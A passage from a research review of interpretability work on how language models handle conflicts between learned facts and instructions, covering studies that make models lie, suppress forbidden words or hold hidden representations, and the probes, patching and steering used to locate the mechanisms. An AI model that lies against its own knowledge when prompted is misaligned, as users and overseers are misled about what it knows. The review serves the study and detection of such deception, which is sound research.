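# Internal mechanisms language models use when their knowledge conflicts with instructions

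## What a conflict between knowledge and instruction is, and how researchers look inside

In research on large language models, a knowledge conflict is a case in which the answer a model gives to a plain question differs from the answer a prompt asks for or presupposes. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and it learns many facts while being trained to do so. A capable model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra". If it is told to lie and asked again, it answers "Sydney". Its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, are the same both times, so the difference arises while the network processes the prompt.

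In this example, "Sydney" is the prescribed answer, the one the instruction calls for, whether or not it is true. (An order to lie could also be met with another false answer, such as "Melbourne".) A user can create the same kind of conflict by forbidding the word "Canberra", insisting that the capital is Sydney, pasting in a document that names the wrong city, asking the model to play someone who has it wrong, or requesting an essay on why Australia chose Sydney as its capital. The outputs alone don't show whether the network handles all of these in one way or in several.

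To study these mechanisms, researchers have to read and change the numbers inside a running model. This mostly limits them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most experiments use models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Larger commercial systems may work differently.

### Knowing and not knowing

If a model has learned the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an instruction to answer "Sydney" creates no conflict. Researchers therefore need to test what a model knows. They usually do this by looking at its behaviour: they first ask it questions under neutral conditions, then keep only the facts it gets right.

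Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this into a procedure. Each of their 1,500 examples pairs a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood with neutral questions about the same proposition. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. Otherwise, they count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own neutral answer, and a neutral answer as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

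One can doubt that a consistent answer amounts to a belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether the concept is useful by asking a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases. For the most capable models, a single number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could be used to put between 80 and 95% of pairs of answers in the right order. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. The cases covered medical screening, a party game with hidden roles and the outcomes of social science experiments. These all involve judgement under uncertainty, so the result applies only loosely to facts such as capital cities. It does suggest that a neutral answer is a less reliable guide to what a small model knows than to what a large one knows.

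A harder problem is that the prompt may change the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. When they gave Gemini the personas from the MASK prompts, simply asking it to stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity. They conclude that some prompts make a model contradict what it believes and others give it a new belief. In the Canberra example, a prompt stating that Australia moved its capital last year might lead the model to answer "Sydney" with no conflict between its belief and its answer. Ren and colleagues exclude such prompts for this reason.

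### The parts of the network

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. Each layer holds a set of attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the running vector at each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

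*h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = *h*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + *a*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + *m*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where *a* is the joint output of the attention heads and *m* the output of the MLP layer. Since layers add to the stream and do not wipe it, something that an early layer wrote can stay readable to the end, unless a later component happens to cancel it.

A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, which copy information from some token positions to others. An MLP layer works on each position separately, so only attention heads can carry the effect of the word "lie" from near the start of a prompt to the final position, where the answer appears. Some heads must do this however the model produces the lie, so finding them does not by itself favour one explanation over another.

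At the last position, after the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, and obtains a score for every word in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits *z*. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

*p*(*w*) = exp(*z*_w) / Σ_v exp(*z*_v)

Experimenters often report the logit difference, here *z*(Canberra) − *z*(Sydney). A difference of 2 makes "Canberra" about 7.4 times as probable as "Sydney". Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to these logits, as opposed to its fixed weights.

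### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build a truth probe, they run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, record the activation *h* at some layer, and fit a vector *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) is high for true statements and low for false ones. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. True and false statements separate along a direction in activation space, called the truth direction. Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every ranking is backwards.

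If a probe still classifies "Canberra is the capital" as true while the model writes "Sydney", the model represents the truth but may not be using it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, but warn that conclusions drawn from its presence alone need care. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) go further in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They would use probes only to generate hypotheses, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal link to the output.

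Truth probes also generalize less well than early results suggested. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth direction a probe finds depends on the layer, the type of task and whether the prompt instructs the model to judge correctness, and that a probe's accuracy can fall to chance when a task requires counting over a list of more than two items. On the ordinary questions used to train probes, the true answer is also the answer the prompt calls for, so a probe may have learned to detect either one.

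*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) shows how easy it is to read too much into a gap between a probe and a model's output. Several groups had found that probes answered factual questions a little more accurately than the models themselves, and some concluded that the models were lying. Liu and colleagues sorted the individual disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions into three types. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In *deception*, a term they kept from earlier work without meaning to imply intent, the model is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right. *Heterogeneity* means that the probe and the model are each better on a different subset of the questions.

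The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers: on science exam questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%, and on a set of factual claims called CREAK, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. But deception, as Liu and colleagues define it, appeared in significant numbers only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In most disagreements, the model or the probe was uncertain. Averaging the two raised the science score to 90.5%, which suggests that they use partly different information, rather than that the probe simply detects what the model conceals. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. When a probe gave an answer 70% confidence, it was right about 70% of the time, while the models' confidence was often far from their accuracy.

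Casper (2023), in a talk with the same title, attributed this to the probe having trained on many examples of the task while the model had seen none. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same data, its own answers scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on the remaining dataset. The study used only linear probes and one prompt format per dataset. Nobody had told either model to say anything false, so the study is about ordinary errors. If a probe can read the correct answer from a model that answers wrongly, that is weak evidence of a knowledge conflict unless the model also answers correctly when asked plainly.

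The *logit lens* reads a provisional answer from the middle of the network. It takes the residual stream after, say, layer 20, normalises it, and applies the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last, which produces a ranking of words at that depth. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, uses the method to find the point at which a correct answer stops ranking first.

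Middle layers may arrange information differently from the final one, in which case the lens's unembedding matrix returns noise. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the common remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer by matching the model's final output. Sharkey and colleagues note that the tuned lens is a less faithful guide to when the model has finished computing. When a model lies, the tuned lens could show "Sydney" before the network has computed that answer, because the lens has learned to predict final outputs. Neither version shows how a vector affects later layers. If "Canberra" is missing from a middle layer's ranking, the network may still hold the fact in a form that only later components can use.

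Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* does not require researchers to choose in advance what to look for. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions, and many of those entries respond to something recognisable. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) applies both probes and sparse autoencoders to models instructed to give wrong answers.

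The reconstruction loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, running on reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, performed like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general web text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data did. Those trained on web text would probably lack a good entry for instructed lying too. Automatic labelling can also score well even on random structure (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*), so a label by itself is weak evidence of what an entry represents.

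### Changing the activations

To learn what the network uses, researchers have to interfere with it. The standard tool is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. The steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) apply directly to the Canberra case. Researchers write two prompts that differ only in the instruction, the first asking for a true answer and the second for a false one. They run the first prompt and save the activations, then run the second but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. They check whether the logit difference moves towards "Canberra", and repeat the process for every component of interest.

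Copying an activation from the honest run into the lying run tests whether it is enough to restore the true answer. Copying the other way tests whether the true answer depends on it. The two tests can give different results when components work together. Suppose that either of two heads can produce the lie alone. Copying one head's honest activation into the lying run changes nothing, because the other head still produces the lie, but copying one head's lying activation into the honest run is enough to produce "Sydney". If the lie needs both heads, the results reverse. So a component may hold the relevant information even if copying its activation alone leaves the output unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, overlooks this possibility when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information lies elsewhere.

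Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between a prompt about Italy and one about France, which picks out what separates "Rome" from "Paris" but misses whatever establishes that the answer should be a city. A patch late in the network also carries the work of all the layers before it, so a strong effect in layer 30 does not show that the lie began there. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that using a different output measure, or corrupting the prompt in a different way, can lead to a different interpretation. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) adds that the conclusions hold only for the hand-written prompt templates used. Patching every head separately can also take too much compute. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), it worked on models of up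 to 8 billion parameters but became intractable on the available hardware from 32 billion.

Ordinary patching of head A affects everything after it. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one target, so researchers can tell whether A affects the output through head B, or directly, with B only strengthening or dampening the signal.

Single-component effects also might not hold when researchers combine them into an explanation. A head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 might not do so after an earlier head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, argue that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether it does. They compared this method with patching two sites together in 185 runs on three models of up to 9 billion parameters. In 171 of the runs, the interaction they were looking for was more than ten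 times as visible under joint patching. They directly measured how much this matters in only one case, a pair of heads from a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives the milk in "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run, so the method's limitation did little harm there.

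*Ablation* removes something and observes what the model does without it. The target may be a component, whose output the experimenter sets to zero or to its average over many prompts. It may also be a direction *r* of length 1, which the experimenter subtracts from the residual stream:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*r*)*r*

If removing an attention head stops the model from lying, the lie depended on that head or on something that passes through it. If the model keeps lying, it is less certain that the lie didn't depend on the head. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head is removed and then take over part of its work, around 70% in one study they cite. Zeroing a component also disrupts everything else it does and can put the network in a state that normal text never produces.

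*Steering* adds a direction to a model's activations instead of removing (ablating) one. In *From Directions to Cones* (2025), models judge short factual statements with "Yes" or "No". Adding a candidate truth direction while the model judges a false statement should turn "No" into "Yes", and ablating it on a true statement should turn "Yes" into "No". A direction that does both causally affects the answer, at least in that format.

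Even when a probe is highly accurate, pushing the model along the probe's direction may not change its output much. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) trained two kinds of probe on the same statements about cities, then pushed LLaMA-2-13B along the resulting directions while it judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch from treating false statements as true, a direction from the difference between average activations scored 0.85. A direction from logistic regression, the more usual way to fit a probe, scored 0.33. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, and similarly concluded that whether an intervention works depends on the direction's geometry as well as on how accurately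 it can be read. Successful steering also does not show that the model normally uses that direction, because a large enough push may produce "Sydney" through a mechanism the model never uses without intervention.

### Five accounts of the same lie

Researchers have proposed several hypotheses about how a network that has learned "Canberra" comes to output "Sydney". Fixed names make these hypotheses easier to discuss, but more than one may be true of the same model or the same answer.

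On the *late override* account, the truth stays represented, but later components replace "Canberra" with a different answer. On the *changed truth representation* account, the instruction acts earlier, altering how the model encodes what is true, so later layers receive different information. On the *answer suppression* account, components lower the probability of the correct word, which leaves another city as the most likely answer. On the *source competition* account, different components promote different answers, some drawing on learned facts and some on the prompt, and the model produces the answer with the strongest total support. On the *bypass* account, the model reaches its answer by a route that does not use the represented truth, as it would if it had learned to respond to "lie about Australia" with the most famous Australian city.

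The predictions below follow from these definitions. The last column best fits a yes-or-no version of the question ("Is Canberra the capital?"), because a truth direction separates true statements from false ones, and the network may store city names elsewhere.

| Account | Does a middle layer favour "Canberra"? | Does a truth probe still work in late layers? | Does removing the truth direction change the answer? |
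|---|---|---|---|
| Late override | Yes, until later layers put "Sydney" ahead | Yes | Yes, if the later components consult the truth in order to avoid it |
| Changed truth representation | Not once the instruction has taken effect | A probe from honest prompts fails or reads in reverse | Yes, if the answer follows the altered encoding |
| Answer suppression | Yes, and then its logit drops | Yes | Little; removing the suppressing components does |
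| Source competition | Sometimes; both cities gain support | Yes | It shifts the balance and flips close cases |
| Bypass | Not necessarily | Yes | No |

Late override and answer suppression look almost alike here, and probabilities cannot distinguish them. If the only possible answers are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits of 12, 10 and 9, then "Sydney" has a probability of 11%. Lowering the logit for "Canberra" to 8 raises the probability of "Sydney" to 67%, though no component promoted "Sydney". Distinguishing the two mechanisms requires examining each answer's logit and what each component adds to it.

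A probe's failure in late layers is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model's representation of truth has changed, but directions drift between layers and between wordings even in honest models, so researchers need to compare the result with that from a neutral prompt of the same length and form. A probe whose predictions are reversed, with an AUROC well below 0.5, is more informative than one that falls to chance. Bypass is the hardest account to establish because it mainly predicts that an intervention will have no effect, and backup components or a badly chosen direction can produce the same result.

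### When to speak of a distinct strategy

A model that outputs "Sydney" under one prompt and "Canberra" under another has changed its behaviour. Four things together would justify the bigger claim that it has a distinct internal strategy for such cases.

The activity of particular components, or along a particular direction, has to differ between the honest and the lying run, and that difference has to causally affect the answer. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to distinguish these two requirements. If activations predict whether a model will refuse a request, this shows only that refusal is readable at that layer. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that the intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that it targets *the* mechanism of refusal. Papers often don't state the assumptions behind their causal claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability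 Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. An audit of 30 papers with two human coders gave a similar result, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

The effect also has to recur with new facts and new wordings. A head that matters for a question about Canberra might matter only for capitals, or only when the instruction contains the word "lie". Averages can hide these limits. Sharkey and colleagues discuss evidence that a circuit may approximate a model's behaviour well over a whole dataset but poorly on any single item.

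The most demanding condition is that the mechanism also appears in other models. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like forms of deception to rely on specialized mechanisms with little in common, and they consider it an empirical question whether a more general one exists. Even outward behaviour varies widely. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave eight models contradictory instructions from a developer and a user. Some models treated the developer's message as authoritative, some were little affected by who was speaking, and some followed the developer less often than their baseline predicted. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the developer in only 10% of the conflicts, so a mechanism found by studying only that model might be specific to it.

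## Forbidding the correct word

A ban on the correct word comes closer than most instructions to isolating answer suppression. Unlike an order to say "Sydney", the instruction "do not say Canberra" gives the network no replacement to promote. When the ban appears only in the prompt, the network itself has to keep the word out of the answer, but outside software can also enforce a ban by blocking the word's tokens. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the party game Taboo, compares token blocking with a written instruction and with editing the model's internal representations.

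### The Forbidden Facts experiment

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied such bans in Llama 2, a family of chat models from Meta. These models are several generations old, so the details may not hold for current ones.

The prompt tells the model to reply with a single word, to answer truthfully, and not to say a forbidden word. It then gives the start of a factual statement, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". If the forbidden word is "California", the model can't answer truthfully without saying it, and Wang and colleagues call the prompt *competing*. If the forbidden word is "Florida" or "floor", there is no conflict. The paired prompts differ only in the forbidden word, so any difference inside the network must come from that word.

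The dataset has 2,634 statements. Wang and colleagues analysed only those where the model gave the correct answer a probability above 50% when another word was forbidden, and where forbidding the correct answer cut its odds at least a hundredfold. Across the dataset, the average cut was more than a thousandfold, enough to lower a word's probability from 96% to about 2%.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the final residual stream vector at the last token position is a sum of 1,057 terms: the initial embedding of the token, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. To measure what component *i* contributes to the suppression, Wang and colleagues take the sum from the non-competing prompt and replace that one term with its value from the competing prompt:

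effect of *i* = LO(*c*ᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} *n*ⱼ) − LO(Σ_j *n*ⱼ)

Here *c* and *n* are component outputs on the competing and non-competing prompts. LO is the log-odds of the correct word, log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the word's probability after the usual normalisation, unembedding and softmax. Log-odds make changes easier to see when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, 99% has log-odds of about 2, and 99.9999% about 6. A component counts as suppressing if its effect, averaged over many pairs, is strongly negative. The replacement changes only the final sum, so the method finds components that directly lower the word's log-odds but misses earlier ones that supply them with information.

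Replacing the 35 most suppressive components suppressed the correct word as much as replacing all 1,057. Of these 35, 28 are attention heads and seven are MLP layers. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 components, respectively, although they contain many more in total. Because some components promote the correct word, the 35 match the net effect but do not include every component involved.

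The wrong answers are also evidence of answer suppression. Suppose that without a conflict the model ranks "Football" first, then "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis". Once "Football" is forbidden, the model reliably answers "Tennis", the first candidate that isn't a variant of the correct word. This can happen without any component promoting "Tennis". If the ban worked by promoting a replacement, there would be no particular reason for the replacement to be the highest-ranked remaining candidate.

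### How the suppressing heads differ

Many of the important heads attend to the forbidden word in the prompt and write a vector that lowers that word's logit. The top ten heads give the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, against 0.9% for the other heads. Wang and colleagues also fed each head the embeddings of single words, to test whether its output lowered that word's logit more than the logits of other words. On their scale, where negative scores mean suppression, the top ten averaged −1.22 and the remaining heads 0.12.

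This description doesn't fit all 35 heads. The top head gives the forbidden word 57% of its attention, but another in the top dozen gives it only 0.04% and suppresses it weakly. A head outside the 35 both attends to the word more and suppresses it more strongly than that one does. The leading heads also attend more to the forbidden word when it is the correct answer, so their behaviour depends on both the ban and the answer the model would otherwise give. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one suppressing head comes to attend to the forbidden word.

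Researchers have also found small sets of attention heads involved in instructed lying, but a small set of components is not necessarily a single mechanism. In Llama 2, the components that suppress the forbidden word do so in different ways.

### The "California" prompt

One head in the 7-billion-parameter model attends to the word "California" even when the prompt forbids a different word. Wang and colleagues used this to make the model suppress a correct answer that was not forbidden. When they forbade "floor" and asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, the model gave "California" a probability of 96.3%. When they added "from California" after "an obedient assistant" in the opening sentence, that probability fell to 17.7% and the top answer became "San Francisco", even though models usually repeat words they have just read.

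To test whether the suppressing components caused the error, Wang and colleagues restored their activations from the original prompt, a few at a time:

| Condition | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, "floor" forbidden | 96.3% |
| "from California" added | 17.7% |
| Top suppressing head restored | 37.3% |
| Top three heads restored | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLP layers restored | 94.3% |

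Some of the apparent obedience to the ban therefore comes from a cruder rule, perhaps something like "when the prompt forbids a word, lower the probability of any word in the prompt that fits as an answer". In ordinary prompts, the forbidden word is usually the only word that fits, so the rule gives the right result.

The same two words also broke the 13-billion-parameter model, whose most likely reply became "Sure thing!". Wang and colleagues found no version that worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had examined attention heads in detail only in the smallest model. They suggest that stronger models may have simpler mechanisms, and that heads and MLP layers may be the wrong units for describing the computation, in which case the 35 components could be parts of fewer mechanisms. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that Llama 2 suppresses answers, but it does little to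 show that the model does so through a single mechanism.

### When the ban fails

Wang and colleagues kept only facts for which the ban worked strongly, so they left out the cases in which it fails. Rana (2026) included these cases in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts with one-word answers. A fifth of the prompts were factual, and the rest came from idioms, common sense and invented scenes. Rana ran each prompt with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the word's probability without the ban was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

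Within this high-probability group, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 on average when it succeeded and by 0.19 when it failed. Some of this gap follows from the definition of failure, but the logit lens shows that the two cases also differ in the late layers. The word gains probability only in the last six of the 28 layers. Its probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls when the ban works, as answer suppression predicts, but keeps rising when the ban fails.

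Rana then patched activations from the run without the ban into the residual stream at the position where the answer begins. In cases where the ban had worked, patching after layer 25 raised the word's probability by at most 0.07. Patching after the final layer, which undoes the ban by construction, raised it by 0.38. The last two layers can therefore reinstate most of the suppression, presumably by attending again to earlier positions that carry the instruction. Patching only one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10.

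In the last layer, for high-probability words, attention lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 when the ban worked and by 0.8 when it failed. The MLP layer raised it by 9.7 when the ban worked and by 12.4 when it failed, a larger difference than attention's. A word can become less likely because some components lower its logit or because others raise it less, and only the first is suppression in the narrow sense. Wang and colleagues did not analyse the seven MLP layers on the Llama 2 list, which might work in either way.

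Naming a word in order to forbid it can also make it more likely. This happened in 27% of failures and 13% of successes in Rana's study. Greater attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" can't explain why bans fail, because it occurred in 90% of failures and 93% of successes.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, disabled attention heads one at a time on prompts containing "do not mention X" followed by other text. About 30% of heads lowered the forbidden word's probability and 27% raised it. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the total rise. The study lacks a comparison prompt that names the word without forbidding it, so the heads that raise its probability may be responding to the mention rather than the ban.

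### Told not to think about a word

A model forbidden to mention a concept can still represent it in its activations. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained probes to detect concepts in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes scored highest when the prompt asked the model to mention the concept, lower when it forbade the concept, and by far the lowest when the concept never came up. Some trace of a forbidden concept is unavoidable, since the prompt names or describes it. Ramnauth and Scassellati note that their evidence doesn't show whether the model uses the remaining information to obey the ban.

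In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write out a given sentence and told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. The instruction doesn't conflict with any fact the models know, but the experiment lets researchers look for a word in the activations while the model writes about something else.

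To find a direction for each word's concept, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the residual stream at each token of the copied sentence, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. Similarities for unrelated words served as the baseline.

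Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it. Most also did so when told not to, though more weakly. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. Representation of the word differed little or not at all between remarks such as "I don't often think about aquariums" and their positive versions, so a negative phrase near the word is not enough to produce the difference seen between the two instructions.

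In newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, the representation of the word they had been told to think about faded to baseline in the final layers. In the Claude 3 models, it was still above baseline at the last layer. Lindsey calls the first pattern "silent" and likens the second to a "motor impulse", as if the model were partly preparing to say the word.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeated the experiment on 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The gap between "think" and "don't think" appeared in all of them, with no clear trend by size. According to the post, this suggests a simple attention mechanism. The fading was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models and absent from the Tulu 3 models. But Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in which the word persisted to the last layer still gave a high probability to the sentence they had to copy. A trace of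 the word at the last layer therefore doesn't necessarily make the model output it, and fading may not be what prevents the model from doing so.

That test left out the sentence's final token, where the models often seemed about to continue. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* examined complete responses and found more leakage. When told to think about a word, Gemma failed to copy the sentence exactly in 712 of 2,500 cases, usually because it worked the word in. When told not to think about the word, it failed in only four, each time because the sentence itself contained the forbidden concept. Gemma seems to have applied the instruction about thinking to its writing. For example, when "bread" was forbidden, it changed "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" to "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

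The Gemma experiment also included a prompt that never mentioned the word, and "don't think" produced a representation barely above that level. In Claude the remaining trace is larger, but it may come from reading the word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested this with the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word, the direction in activation space that on average makes a model more likely to say it now or later. "Do not think about X" left the word about as detectable as a bare mention did, and calling the word irrelevant to the task made it less detectable. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when a forbidden concept becomes detectable despite the instruction, "damn" and "failure" often do too. Anthropic suggests Claude is recognising its own lapse, but the lens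 shows only which words the activations make more likely.

Gurnee and colleagues also report causal evidence from one example task. Claude needed the word's direction in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept, but needed it only in late layers to name the concept. In that task, at least, the model has to represent the forbidden word to avoid it, much as the leading heads in Llama 2 attend to the word they suppress.

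## Telling a model to lie: which components produce the false answer

A model told to lie must avoid the true answer and find another, which the prompt need not supply, whereas a model told not to say "Canberra" only has to avoid that word. To lie, the network could first retrieve the fact, then read the instruction, form a false answer and write it out. Researchers have looked for these steps mainly in Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

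### Forty-six heads in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, an early attempt to locate the responsible components, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Llama-2-70B-chat whether simple statements on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, were true or false. They kept the questions easy by using only statements that the 7-billion-parameter version judged correctly with a probability above 85%. They treated the model as lying only when its accuracy fell well below 50%, because a confused model would be right about half the time. If a model is almost always wrong, its answers must depend on some information about the truth.

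When told to lie, the model often put filler words before "True" but not before "False", which skewed any measurement of its first word. Campbell and colleagues solved this by writing the start of the answer themselves, for example "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". The model was then correct less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts and more than 95% of the time with the best honest ones. The same prompts worked poorly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions.

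One prompt told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lying. Following this instruction would have produced the same answers as lying, but the model still labeled 81 to 91% of the science statements correctly. This suggests that the model doesn't lie by applying a general rule for swapping the two words. However, the prompt also told it to complete the task "competently", which may have encouraged correct answers.

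Campbell and colleagues then trained truth probes on the outputs of individual attention heads. In the early and middle layers, many probes trained on honest prompts also worked on prompts that told the model to lie. After about layer 23 of 80, many labeled true statements false and false statements true, a change that later studies describe as a rotation of the truth direction.

Patching pointed to the same part of the network. The researchers copied attention outputs from the honest run into the lying run at the last 25 token positions, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find out which of the 320 heads in these layers mattered, they left one head at a time out of the patch and checked whether accuracy fell on 50 science statements. Accuracy fell for 46 heads, or 0.9% of the heads in the model. Patching only these 46 raised accuracy on the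 full set of science statements to 83%, more than patching all 320 did. Some of the other heads may therefore push the output away from the honest answer, though Campbell and colleagues also suggest that patching so many heads adds noise.

The researchers selected the 46 heads using one lying prompt and one topic. The table shows how well the same heads worked with other instructions and on statements about inventions, a topic with some of the weakest results. The question and the opening of the answer are the same in every row. With an honest prompt, the model was right on 96.2% of the science statements and 81.1% of the invention statements.

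| Instruction to the model | Science: accuracy before and after patching | Inventions: accuracy before and after patching |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer (used to select the heads) | 4.4% → 83.0% | 19.7% → 40.2% |
| Answer "in a lying manner" | 2.5% → 88.1% | 6.3% → 49.6% |
| Answer "in a deceptive manner" | 8.2% → 88.7% | 14.2% → 61.4% |
| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 2.5% → 78.0% | 12.6% → 39.4% |
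| Answer "in an inaccurate manner" | 2.5% → 44.0% | 11.8% → 35.4% |

The patch usually restored honest answers about science, but it often left accuracy on inventions at or below chance. The results also depended on wording. When the answer began with a different opening, accuracy under the "lying manner" prompt reached 98.1% on science and 89.0% on inventions after patching.

Campbell and colleagues also copied the heads' activations from the lying run into the honest run. With the prompt used to select the heads, this cut accuracy on science statements from 96.2% to 19.5%. With the "deceptive manner" prompt, it cut accuracy only to 71.1%, and it made almost no difference on statements about companies. Under that prompt, lying seems to depend on the 46 heads together with something else, since changing these heads mostly undid the lie but did not reliably create it.

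The 46 heads do not directly produce the false answer. When the researchers measured how much each layer's attention adds directly to the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, layers before 40 added almost nothing, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it. On the science statements, patching only the last position brought accuracy to 8.8%, patching the last five brought it to 35.2%, and patching the last 15 brought it to 70.4%. Much of what makes the model lie is therefore already present before the position where it has to answer.

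### Between the question and the answer

A model told to lie about whether a statement is true only has to choose the other of two answers, "True" or "False", while a model told to lie about the capital of Australia has to come up with another city. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied this second kind of lie in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with questions that have one-word answers.

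The researchers focused on a part of the prompt that users don't see. Chat software puts every conversation into a fixed template, with a few tokens between the question and the reply to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks, but the network runs all its layers at each of them and can use them for other computation.

The logit lens suggests that a model told to lie moves from the true answer to several false candidates before it responds. Huan and colleagues told the model to lie and then asked for the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the late layers ranked "Canberra" first with high confidence, even though the instruction to lie came earlier in the prompt. At a later template token, the candidates included "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with no clear favourite. At the last token, the model settled on "Melbourne".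 The early candidates never appeared in the output because the final layer switched each time to the next piece of the template.

Huan and colleagues call this *rehearsal* and note that it also happens when the model tells the truth, so it is not in itself a sign of lying. The example also complicates the late override account, because "Canberra" and the false candidates are strongest at different token positions. The network can therefore leave the fact in place and build the lie a few tokens later, without having to replace one with the other in the same residual stream.

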